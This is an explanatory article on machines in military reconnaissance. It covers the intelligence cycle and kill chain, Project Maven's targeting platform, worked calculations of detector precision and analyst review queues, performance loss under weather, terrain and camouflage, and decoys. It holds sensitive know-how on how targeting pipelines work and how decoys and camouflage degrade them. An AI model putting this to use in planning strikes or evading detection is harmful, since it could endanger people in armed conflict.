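# Robots and sensor networks as teammates in military reconnaissance: what changes when machines process data faster than human analysts

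## From sensors to intelligence reports: how reconnaissance works and where machines enter

Military reconnaissance is the search for information about an opponent and about the land, sea and air in which that opponent operates. Armed forces usually treat it as one part of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which covers both collecting such information and processing it into something a commander can use. Until recently, people did nearly all of the processing. They developed film, watched video, listened to intercepted radio traffic and wrote reports. Over the past decade, the United States and some of its allies have begun using software to examine much of this material before people do, and they increasingly send robots to gather it.

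Soldiers and engineers usually use "human-machine team" to mean people and machines that divide a task and adjust to one another while doing it. Advocates expect the machines' speed to win the initiative, meaning that their side chooses when, where and how to act next and the opponent must react. Critics fear that people who approve a machine's findings at that speed no longer decide very much. Both views depend on which parts of the work machines have taken over, which is easier to see by following a single observation from start to finish.

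### One launcher, from question to report

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) lists six categories of intelligence work in US joint forces: planning and direction; collection; processing and exploitation; analysis and production; dissemination and integration; and evaluation and feedback. The sequence is usually called the intelligence cycle, although the steps overlap and run continuously. Other countries divide the work differently. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* includes analysis in a single function called processing. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) also separates intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), which yields data and information, from intelligence itself, which analysts produce from that material.

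Suppose a drone films a mobile missile launcher at the edge of a wood. The process begins before the drone takes off, when a commander's staff writes down what it most needs to know, such as the state of the opponent's air defences. The staff then breaks this into narrower questions, such as where a particular missile battery now stands, and a collection manager picks a sensor that can collect the answers. People still frame the questions, while software can show them which aircraft are free and nearby. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* cautions commanders against tasking sensors without an idea of what they may collect. Detection software that runs on every incoming feed, however, produces findings that nobody asked for, and somebody must then decide whether they matter.

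In the next stage, collection, a pilot and a camera operator traditionally controlled the drone and its camera throughout the flight, but autopilots now do much of the routine flying. Hagos, El Alami and Rawat (2024), in *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations*, distinguish automation, which follows rules that programmers fixed in advance, from autonomy, in which a system perceives, plans and acts towards a goal with some degree of self-governance. A drone that flies between preset points is automated in this sense, while one that detects the launcher, leaves its route and circles for a better view is partly autonomous.

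Processing and exploitation turn the raw video into something an analyst can use, and machines have changed this step the most. Analysts used to watch the footage as it arrived, type out what they saw and cut still pictures from it. Now a computer-vision model, which is software trained on labelled pictures to recognise certain kinds of object, examines the frames and draws a box around anything that resembles a launcher. Each item flagged for a person to review is called an alert, and the analyst confirms it, corrects its label or rejects it. Two measures of alert quality are the false-alarm rate, which is the share of irrelevant objects that the software flags, and precision, which is the share of alerts that are correct. If real launchers are rare, a model can have a low false-alarm rate and still have poor precision.

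U.S. Air Force doctrine separates this step from analysis because information about a threat or a fleeting target must go out at once, before anyone has fully assessed it against all other sources. A launcher that may fire within minutes is one example. The fastest route to the commander therefore skips the stage at which analysts would normally test the sighting.

The doctrine divides that stage, analysis and production, into four parts. Analysts file the sighting with related items, judge the reliability and credibility of its source, compare it with known facts and assumptions, and decide what the new activity means. For the launcher, they might consider the video alongside an intercepted radar signal, last week's satellite picture and the knowledge that this opponent builds decoys. Software is well suited to the filing and to sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into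 one estimate of what is where. It is less suited to dealing with deception. Joint doctrine asks analysts to counter deception by confirming earlier conclusions with several methods and processes, according to the Congressional Research Service, and running two algorithms on the same picture of a decoy launcher hardly counts as using two methods.

Intelligence once reached its users through annotated prints, telephone calls and briefings. These are still used, but a shared digital map now carries much of the information. Air Force doctrine warns of circular reporting, in which intermediate agencies keep passing on the same information until it saturates the channels. A shared map can prevent this by keeping one entry per object, but it can also hide the repetition if three symbols come from one image and a hurried reader takes them for three sightings.

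In the last category, evaluation and feedback, planners use measures of performance and measures of effectiveness. Measures of performance count things such as sorties flown, pictures taken or alerts issued per hour. Measures of effectiveness assess how valuable the intelligence was to its users, including whether the reported launcher was in fact a launcher and whether the commander learned of it in time.

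### From report to strike

If the commander may want to destroy the launcher, the same observation also enters the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. The US military lists these steps as find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The list goes back to an October 1996 speech in which General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything that moved on the earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

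The drone's first detection is the find step. In the fix step, staff point more sensors at the object to confirm its identity and exact location. They then track it, and if they lose it behind a hill, they may have to start again. Staff make most of the judgments in the target step, where they check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to civilians, match a weapon to the desired effect and obtain approval. The alert is now a nomination, a proposed target that awaits a human decision. Engagement and assessment follow, and assessment again requires sensors. The U.S. Air Force notes that the target step can take longest because it has so many requirements, and recommends doing parts of it in parallel with other steps when time is short.

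*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts a strike from before the era of machine detection that gives an idea of how the time divides among the steps. On 7 April 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. Commanders re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and it had bombed the site by 3 p.m. About four-fifths of the hour had passed before the aircraft turned, so a faster bomber would have saved little time. The strike also missed Hussein, whom US troops captured alive that December, and more speed in the later steps could not have corrected an error in the first two.

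### More data than analysts

Armed forces turned to software chiefly because they had too few analysts. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States had more cameras in the air than trained analysts to watch their footage, and some drones recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS. Breaking Defense (2017) described the same problem when the Pentagon began its first large project to deal with it. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led that project, ruled out hiring as the solution because adding 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

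The Pentagon has published no precise figure for the shortage. A commonly cited estimate comes from Maxar, a commercial satellite company, whose chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Eighty-five years is about 31,000 days, so keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts, and Shanahan's thousand would make little difference. The estimate does not measure military need, because much of any day's satellite imagery shows open sea, forest or cloud, and no intelligence service wants a person to study all of it. But it does show that a person or a machine must choose which images analysts review.

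Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was founding director of the Pentagon project, described a different bottleneck in a March 2026 interview. He recalled that analysts had spent about 3 percent of their time on analysis and 97 percent on gathering the data. They used separate systems for video, radar and signals, some of which produced paper printouts in different rooms. His figure is a loose recollection, and he had a stake in the solution. If it is even roughly right, though, perfect detection software alone would have saved almost no time, because analysts would still have had to gather the rest of the data. Joining the databases would have saved more.

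### Sensors, robots and where the processing happens

The simplest machines used in reconnaissance are stationary sensors. Seismic sensors detect ground vibrations from footsteps or vehicles, and acoustic sensors pick up engines and voices. Both are cheap, run for long periods on little power and cover only a small area. They detect that something has passed much more reliably than they identify what it was.

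In Operation Igloo White, which ran from the late 1960s until 1973, US aircraft dropped thousands of acoustic and seismic sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route through Laos. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a centre at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where computers and analysts estimated convoy movements, and the Air Force sent bombers to attack the convoys. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed very large numbers of trucks, but intelligence analysts in Washington doubted the totals. North Vietnamese soldiers reportedly learned to set off the sensors with false noises. The operation already had most elements of present systems, including remote sensing, central computing and a dispute over what the machines had found.

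Mobile platforms can take sensors where they are needed. Drones give close, continuous video, ground robots can inspect a building or look over a bank, and uncrewed vessels carry radar, cameras or sonar on long patrols. According to *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence procurement agency, most uncrewed systems fly, because land has far more obstacles and more ways for people to fool a machine, while the sea hampers communication and ships have limited room for data and power. Satellites cover wide areas but pass over a given place on a schedule. Cloud blocks their optical cameras but not their radars, which form images from reflected radio waves.

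Engineers must also decide where the software runs. In central processing, the drone sends its video to a ground station, whose computers can compare it with other sources, but the video uses a lot of radio bandwidth and an opponent can jam the link. The alternative is to process the data on board. Joseph Conroy, an engineer at the Army Research Laboratory, told the Army News Service that a robot that does this can send a much smaller result and, if the radio fails, can finish its mission and hand over the data afterwards. However, an analyst who receives a label and a set of coordinates cannot re-examine video that never left the aircraft, and has to trust the label or ask for another pass.

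### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software platform for combining sensor data, displaying AI detections and managing targets. It began with a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum of 26 April 2017, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, in which Deputy Secretary Bob Work wrote that the department had taken only tentative steps with AI and needed to move much faster. The team had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and US forces were soon using its software against the Islamic State group. The team's immediate focus was 38 classes of object in drone video, according to a U.S. Department of Defense news article.

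Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over as the main contractor. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps then worked with the project to turn software into something a headquarters could use. "Maven" now refers both to the whole Pentagon programme, which includes the detection models, and to the Maven Smart System, the platform on which staff see the models' output alongside other information. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the platform become a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget.

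CSIS gives the fullest public account of how the platform works. The platform starts with data feeds. Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, used 179 of them in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite feeds and put a yellow box around each potential target, and users can confirm or correct the labels. A single map then combines video, several kinds of radar, signals intelligence and documents with the positions of friendly forces.

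Users can move directly from the map to the kill chain. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected object, such as the launcher, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, showing the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this process previously took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes a similar description from Probasco's research centre, of a manual process open to error at every stage from data collection to permission to fire. Because a person formally decides, the platform counts as a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses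 data and makes recommendations.

A newer layer consists of large language models, the general-purpose text models behind chatbots. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that these models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, pick out patterns over time, and help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. Computer vision that draws a box around a launcher is doing processing, but a language model that suggests what the launcher's arrival means is doing analysis, which doctrine had left to people. Anthropic's Claude supplied this layer until a dispute in 2026 over the company's limits on surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, after which the Pentagon moved to remove it. When CSIS wrote, outsiders could not tell which model would replace Claude.

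Much of this description comes from parties with something to sell or defend. Palantir's unpublished documents are the source for the platform's six "baseline capabilities", the names and functions of the language-model tools, and a feature that helps staff clear intelligence for release to allies. Palantir also claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS's estimate of roughly 80,000 current users is a projection that applies this rate to a reported 20,000 in May 2025. The claim that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster, and that language models make it another five times faster, comes from an anonymous official in Manson's book. CSIS writes that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but its figures, from exercises and from the 2026 war in Iran, cover targets, staff and time, and don't measure how often the detections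 were right.

### Tool or teammate

Military writers often call systems like these teammates. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication* (Fout and Ploski, 2018), a design study for a Marine Corps robot, gives a practical account of what would justify the name. It considers a fireteam, the smallest Marine infantry unit, in which one member is a machine, and asks that the interface make the machine observable, predictable and directable. The robot is observable if the Marines can see what it is doing and what condition it is in, predictable if they can foresee what it will do next well enough to plan around it, and directable if they can change its behaviour during the task. A drone would meet all three criteria if it showed the picture behind its alert, circled when its crew expected it to and broke off when told. These are matters of degree,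 and engineers can test for them without settling whether a machine has intentions.

Rickli and colleagues use a much stricter definition of teaming, under which members depend on one another, shift roles as the work goes on, communicate in both directions and share an understanding of the situation. By that standard, they find no human-machine teams in operation anywhere. They place Project Maven between a tool and a collaborator, since its software flags objects but takes no part in deciding who does what. They object to the British defence ministry's description of teaming as the effective integration of people, AI and robotics, because it would cover any drone operator with image-recognition software and a link to the artillery. Their assessment dates from early 2024. Language models that converse and propose plans have since weakened the part about communication, but the part about shared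 roles and mutual understanding is less clearly out of date.

Some researchers would stop using the word "teammate" for machines. They regard teamwork as a relationship between people that involves solidarity and mutual obligation, and they think the word encourages soldiers to expect both from a machine. A human-factors specialist whom Rickli and colleagues interviewed took nearly the opposite view, arguing that machines differ so much from people that human teams are the wrong standard and engineers need not meet it.

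*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted 53 experimental papers by features such as who leads, how members communicate and how much each depends on the others. It found five distinct kinds of team, all called "human-AI teams". In one experiment, a person and a face-recognition system controlled entry to a building. In another, two people and an AI flew a photographic reconnaissance mission. A finding about trust in the first experiment may not hold in the second, so anyone who cites research on "human-AI teams" in support of a military system needs to check which kind the researchers studied.

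### Who can stop what

The arrangement between person and machine, whatever it is called, determines what happens when the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval, so the alert about the launcher stays on the analyst's screen until the analyst confirms it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it, so the alert goes out to every headquarters while the analyst is still looking. One system can use both arrangements. For example, it might turn a second camera towards the wood unless a person vetoes it, but require approval for a strike. Neither term specifies how much time the person has, how many machines they supervise or what they can see besides the machine's own output.

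People make two opposite errors when a machine advises them. Automation bias is following the machine's advice when the available evidence shows it to be wrong, as when an analyst confirms a launcher although the video shows a timber lorry. Algorithm aversion is rejecting the machine's advice when it is right, or more reliable than the alternative. An analyst who has dismissed forty false alarms in a morning and then dismisses a real launcher may be showing this aversion. According to Rickli and colleagues, people who trust a machine too little lose its benefits, and people who trust it too much give up their control over it. Training against one error can easily encourage the other, since a general warning to be sceptical makes an analyst doubt good alerts as well as bad ones. Evidence from a source other than the machine helps, but an analyst with one video feed and a few seconds may not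 have any.

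## The arithmetic of machine detection and human review

The time an analyst can spend on each alert depends on how many objects the sensors record, how many of those objects matter, how often the software makes mistakes and how many analysts are on shift. The figures below for launchers, detectors and staff illustrate how these quantities affect one another and do not describe any real system.

### Why most alerts are false

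Suppose sensors over a region record 100,000 objects a day, 100 of which are missile launchers. Detection software flags 95 percent of the launchers (its detection rate, or recall) and 1 percent of the other 99,900 objects (its false-alarm rate). Analysts therefore receive 95 true alerts and 999 false ones a day, so only about 9 percent of the alerts are correct (the software's precision).

The general formula is:

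precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate (the share of all objects that are launchers), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With b = 0.001, d = 0.95 and f = 0.01, precision is 0.00095 / (0.00095 + 0.00999), or 0.087.

People who estimate the answer by intuition usually guess far too high because they ignore the base rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined the same problem in software that detects computer break-ins. If intruders left 20 of a site's million daily log entries, a detector that caught every intrusion would still need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. He concluded that the false-alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits a detector of rare events. Likewise, perfect detection of the launchers would raise precision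 only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise it to 49 percent.

Published test results can hide this problem. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022), a US Army Research Laboratory paper, cites a test set in which 40 percent of the items were real attacks. If 40 percent of the objects were launchers, the detector above would have a precision of 98 percent. Overall accuracy can also mislead, because software that never raised an alert would classify 99.9 percent of the objects correctly, slightly more than the detector does. In Maven's first field trial, according to UAS Vision, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time at first and about 80 percent a week or so later. Its precision on rare targets can't be determined from those figures. Erbacher also found that authors use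 "false-alarm rate" for several different quantities, including the share of alerts that are false. By that definition, the detector's false-alarm rate is 91 percent instead of 1 percent.

### Minutes, then seconds

Twenty analysts working eight hours have 9,600 minutes between them, or 8.8 minutes for each of the 1,094 alerts. Without the software, they would have had less than six seconds for each of the 100,000 objects.

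Now suppose that the force flies more drones and collects ten times as much imagery, with the same mix of objects. More computers can process it just as quickly, but they produce 10,940 alerts, which leaves the same twenty analysts 53 seconds for each. Review is now the bottleneck, so a faster detector would deliver each alert sooner without giving analysts more time to check it.

The average may make the problem look worse than it is, because an analyst can reject many false alerts at a glance. If nine-tenths of the original 999 took ten seconds each, the team would have about 48 minutes for every remaining alert. Erbacher reports that people in cybersecurity often make this argument and that nobody validates it. The argument depends on false alerts being easy to recognize, and an opponent's decoys are built to look real.

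### Choosing the threshold

A detector normally gives each object a score, and its operators choose the threshold above which a score becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more launchers but also flags more lorries. The table shows the same detector at four thresholds, assuming that the scores of launchers and of other objects follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the rates used above.

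| False-alarm rate | Launchers flagged (of 100) | False alerts | Precision | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 2% | 1.9 minutes |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% | 8.8 minutes |
| 0.1% | 81 | 100 | 45% | 53 minutes |
| 0.01% | 60 | 10 | 86% | 2.3 hours |

No row is best for every purpose. Precision of 9 percent is acceptable if a headquarters only wants to point another camera at each object, but not if it intends to bomb what it finds. Analysts spend time on each false alarm but never see the launchers the system misses, so staff complaints will tend to push the threshold up.

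### Adding a second sensor

Suppose a radar then checks every alert from the camera, keeping 90 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. About 85 launchers and 50 other objects remain. Precision rises to about 63 percent, and the analysts have more than an hour for each alert. But the two sensors together miss 14 or 15 of the 100 launchers, because the camera missed five and the radar discarded another nine or ten.

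The force could instead let either sensor raise an alert. If the radar scanned all 100,000 objects with the same error rates, the two sensors together would miss almost no launchers, but the analysts would receive about 5,900 false alerts.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) states the rule in a form that makes such combinations easier to follow. Before any sensor reports, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 999. The camera's alert multiplies these odds by 95, which is the camera's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, and the radar's confirmation multiplies them by 18. The resulting odds are 1,710 to 999, a probability of 63 percent. Multiplying is valid only if the radar's errors are independent of the camera's.

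Suppose instead that a tenth of the false alerts come from objects that resemble launchers to both sensors, such as lorries with a similar outline and metal frame. The radar keeps all of these and 5 percent of the rest, and precision falls from 63 to 37 percent. Precision is 14 percent if half of the false alerts are of this kind, and 8 percent if all of them are. That last figure is slightly worse than with the camera alone, because the radar then removes some real launchers and no false alerts.

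*Multi-Sensor Fusion for False-Alarm Reduction by Timed Electromechanical Corroboration* (2026), a paper on medical sensors, gives a more general formula for sensors with bell-shaped noise of equal size. The second sensor adds (μ₂ − ρμ₁)² / (1 − ρ²) to the squared separation between real events and background, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the shifts a real event causes in each sensor's reading and ρ is the correlation between their noise. If the two sensors are equally good, the second adds as much as the first when ρ is zero, a third as much when ρ is 0.5 and a ninth as much when ρ is 0.8.

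Correlation can also help when the sensors respond differently. If two microphones pick up the same wind but only one is close enough to pick up an engine, software can subtract the wind. This requires knowing how the sensors' noise is related. According to *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018), earlier methods for combining correlated decisions needed this kind of information in advance, which an army entering unfamiliar territory may not have.

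Programs that examine the same picture can also make the same errors. According to *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), this can happen when they share training data, a design or a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks). Most measurements of the effect come from language models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, so the two best products may be less independent than two mediocre ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84 percent while the best single model scored 90.5 percent, because the models that failed a question usually picked the same wrong answer.

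These results come from text questions, and image detectors could differ, but the closest evidence on vehicles is consistent with them. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that camouflage patterns generated against certain detectors also cut detection scores by at least 47 percent on other detectors that were not used to design the patterns.

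### The review queue

Alerts come in bursts, such as when a convoy passes or a drone reaches a town, but dividing the analysts' minutes by the number of alerts assumes that they arrive evenly. Queueing theory's basic single-server model instead has one reviewer, with random arrivals and random handling times. If alerts arrive at a rate of a per hour and the reviewer can handle c per hour, an alert spends an average of 1 / (c − a) hours waiting and being reviewed.

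If a reviewer can check 60 alerts an hour, the average delay is 6 minutes when 50 arrive each hour and 30 minutes when 58 arrive. A 16 percent increase in arrivals therefore makes the delay five times as long. At 58 an hour, a launcher that stays in one place for twenty minutes will often be gone before anyone looks at the alert, even though the reviewer can check more alerts than arrive. At 60 or more, the backlog grows without limit.

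*Queue & AI* (2026) breaks the waiting time into three factors: congestion, the average time per task, and how much that time varies. Suppose nine alerts in ten take 30 seconds and the tenth takes five and a half minutes. The average is still one minute, but at 58 arrivals an hour the mean delay rises from 30 to 48 minutes because quick alerts wait behind slow ones. Software that shortens the average review can therefore lengthen the queue if it makes review times more variable or brings in more work.

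The 8.8 minutes per alert in the earlier example are therefore a maximum. Analysts who used all of them on every alert would have no slack, and their backlog would grow. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud checks on instant payments, keeps its review team busy about 80 percent of the time and counts an alert as expired if nobody reaches it while the payment can still be stopped. If the launcher team were also busy 80 percent of the time, it would have about seven minutes per alert.

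### Four ways out, and what each costs

When a headquarters receives more alerts than its analysts can review, it has four options: add staff, spend less time on each alert, raise the threshold for alerts, or approve alerts automatically.

Adding analysts preserves the quality of review, but the number needed grows in proportion to the data collected. A team of 20 would have to grow to 200 to review ten times the imagery. Erbacher made a similar calculation for network traffic. If 0.37 percent of data packets triggered a false alert and each analyst cleared 12 alerts an hour, one large organisation would need about 37,000 analysts per shift. He used traffic figures from 2011 and counted each packet separately, which exaggerates the problem compared with grouping packets into sessions. Military software can do similar grouping by merging thousands of video frames of one lorry into one alert.

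*Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010) draws on models of human decision-making in which the chance of a correct answer stays low until a critical viewing time and then jumps. If these models are right, cutting the time per alert from 8.8 minutes to 53 seconds could have little effect on accuracy for an object that takes 20 seconds to recognise, but could sharply reduce it for one that takes two minutes. The US Army has discussed small teams that examine 1,000 targets an hour, according to Army Times. In a team of twenty, each person would have 72 seconds per target if they all did nothing else.

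Raising the detection threshold shortens the queue of alerts, but the detector misses more launchers. Ten times the imagery would contain 1,000 launchers among a million objects. To give analysts 8.8 minutes per alert again, the detector in the table would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.04 percent, and it would miss about 275 launchers instead of 50. It would still find far more launchers than it did in the smaller collection, so the tradeoff may be good if the aim is to find as many as possible but bad if a single missed launcher can destroy a city.

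Automatic approval removes the queue, and every false alert passes to the next step. With the camera alone, about ten of every eleven approved objects would not be launchers. With an independent radar added, more than one in three would not be. Approving only the highest-scoring objects reduces the share of errors but again misses more launchers. Approval can also become automatic in practice with a person still at the screen. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays Katrina Manson's account of an artillery targeter, sceptical at first, who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. He may have been right to accept them, but only checking his decisions against known answers could establish that.

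### When the error rates change

All these calculations treat the detection and false-alarm rates as fixed. Engineers measure them on particular images, but the weather, ground, vehicles and opponent's behaviour may differ in the field.

Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, tested the effect of weather on object detection in simulated drone pictures of a city. A detector trained in clear conditions had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.62 on clear pictures. On three sets with mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and leaves, its precision fell to between 0.16 and 0.50 and its recall to between 0.14 and 0.35. Detectors trained in any one kind of bad weather performed better on these sets. Adding rules that discard implausible detections raised the clear-weather detector's precision to between 0.54 and 0.65. Its recall fell slightly further, since the rules can only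 remove detections, not recover missed objects.

Darkness can impair detection software more than bad weather does. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three person detectors on daylight photographs from search-and-rescue drones that had been digitally darkened and distorted, with thresholds fixed beforehand as they would be on a real mission. Heavy simulated rain reduced the detectors' recall by at most 11 percent on one of the two photo sets, while low light reduced it to zero on both. On 300 real night photographs, the detectors found 2 of 759 people. The paper is a preprint by high-school students, and armed forces would often use infrared cameras at night. But it also points out a problem that applies to any sensor, which is that the operator sees the same empty picture whether nobody is there or the software has missed someone. Analysts working through a review queue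 would be unable to distinguish this failure from a night when nobody was there.

Some detectors lose much less in bad conditions. *REOBench* (2025) tested models on satellite images distorted by cloud, haze, blur and other effects, and one model's detection score fell only from 62 to 57 on average. A buyer therefore cannot assume a standard drop in performance and has to test each detector in the conditions where it will be used.

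Recognition can also become much less accurate on new terrain. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images taken on sandstone and bare soil. It was right 96.8 percent of the time on held-out images from those scenes, but only 22.8 percent of the time among factories, city streets and woodland. When Shaya removed the vehicles and left only the background, the network identified three-quarters of them correctly in the familiar scenes, so it had partly learned where each vehicle had been parked. Training and testing with the background hidden raised accuracy in the new scenes to only 30.8 percent, and using a model already trained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem.

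Accuracy also depended on the radar's downward viewing angle. It averaged 57 percent when the nearest angle in the training data was 15 degrees away, and 26 percent when it was 45 degrees away. Shaya also gave the network images from the new angle for most vehicle types but not for a few. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy on those few was 9 percent, down from 22 percent when no type had such images, and the network labeled most of them as types that did have them. A network could misidentify an opponent's rarely photographed vehicle in the same way. The study is a single-author preprint and tests naming vehicles rather than finding them, but the review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes similar losses across the field when the angle, the target's configuration or the sensor settings change.

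Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under foliage, netting or special coatings. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training data raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9. The test used close-up photographs from the ground, which show more detail than a drone would capture at altitude. The vehicles were mostly plain to see, and the detector's main difficulty was telling one type from another.

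Changes like these can lengthen or shorten the review queue. If fog over unfamiliar ground cut the launcher detector's recall to 60 percent and raised its false-alarm rate to 3 percent, analysts would face about 3,060 alerts a day, 2 percent of them correct, and have three minutes to review each. If darkness made the detector miss nearly everything, analysts would have almost no alerts to review and plenty of time for each.

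Decoys can produce false alerts even when the software works as designed. When the 18th Airborne Corps first tried an algorithm on satellite images in late 2020, the tank it had to find was inflatable, according to Army Times, so success in the exercise meant flagging an object that an opponent might use as bait. If an opponent added 200 imitation launchers realistic enough to fool both the camera and the radar, the camera's alerts would rise from 1,094 to 1,284, an increase the analysts would hardly notice. However, precision among the alerts that both sensors confirm would drop from 63 to 28 percent. A hurried headquarters is most likely to trust these confirmed alerts, which helps explain why decoys appeal to an opponent.

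## Theories of speed, surprise and the initiative

If the analysts keep up with their queue and the software's error rates do not rise in the field, the headquarters learns about the launcher at the edge of the wood sooner than it used to. Military theorists have disagreed about how much such speed matters since before machines could recognise a launcher.

### Inside the opponent's loop

Advocates of speed usually start from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot who described combat as a contest between two decision cycles. His observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop appears even in popular pieces such as 24/7 Wall St.'s *4 Ways AI Will Redefine Warfare* (2025). Each side observes the situation, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do and acts. Its action changes the situation, so both sides have to observe again. Boyd partly attributed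 the success of American F-86 pilots over Korea to their aircraft's wide canopy and hydraulic controls. The opposing MiG-15 climbed better, but the canopy let F-86 pilots see more and the controls let them switch sooner from one manoeuvre to the next.

The same reasoning applies on the ground. Suppose Blue completes a cycle in 10 minutes and Red needs 30. At noon Red sees a Blue column at a bridge, and at 12:30 Red's shells land there. The column left at 12:10 and changed direction at 12:20, so Red has acted on outdated information. After a few rounds, Red's commanders must either keep acting on old information or wait until they understand what is happening, and either way Blue chooses the next move. Soldiers call this getting inside the opponent's decision loop. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, gives it as part of the reason armed forces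 want AI, and cites Robert Work, who signed the memorandum that created Project Maven, on operating at "machine speed".

The advantage depends on the gap between the two sides' decision cycles and on how quickly the situation changes. If a launcher stays in place for 20 minutes, a force that needs 30 minutes to strike will miss it and a force that needs 15 can hit it. Going from 15 minutes to 5 adds little unless the launcher fires during those 10 minutes. Faster sensing shortens only the observation part of the cycle.

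Boyd gave the most weight to orientation, because it governs what people notice and which options occur to them. Detection software mainly speeds up observation. A commander who expects an attack from the north and reads each new alert as confirmation gains nothing from getting the alerts sooner.

### What must hold for speed to pay

A side that acts quickly on a wrong picture makes its mistake sooner and leaves less time for another source to expose it. Software other than detectors also loses accuracy in unfamiliar conditions. An essay in the newsletter codeproject points out that models which had reliably predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains began to fail when COVID-19 changed people's habits. Such models are likely to do even worse in war, because an enemy will also be trying to fool them. Marijan writes in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that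 faster targeting also lets mistakes spread faster.

The faster side also needs the means to act on what it finds. If software nominates 200 targets a day to a brigade with enough missiles to strike 20, the brigade can choose better targets but can't strike more of them. It may even do worse if it fires at whatever the software finds first. Horowitz argues that the states that gain most from a new technology are generally those that work out the strategy and doctrine to use it, and that this matters more than leading in the technology itself.

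Finally, faster decisions give an advantage only if the opponent has to compete on speed. Instead of matching Blue's ten minutes, Red can spread out its columns, keep its radios silent, or issue orders in advance so that units can act without a new decision. It can also use minefields, which need no further decisions once laid.

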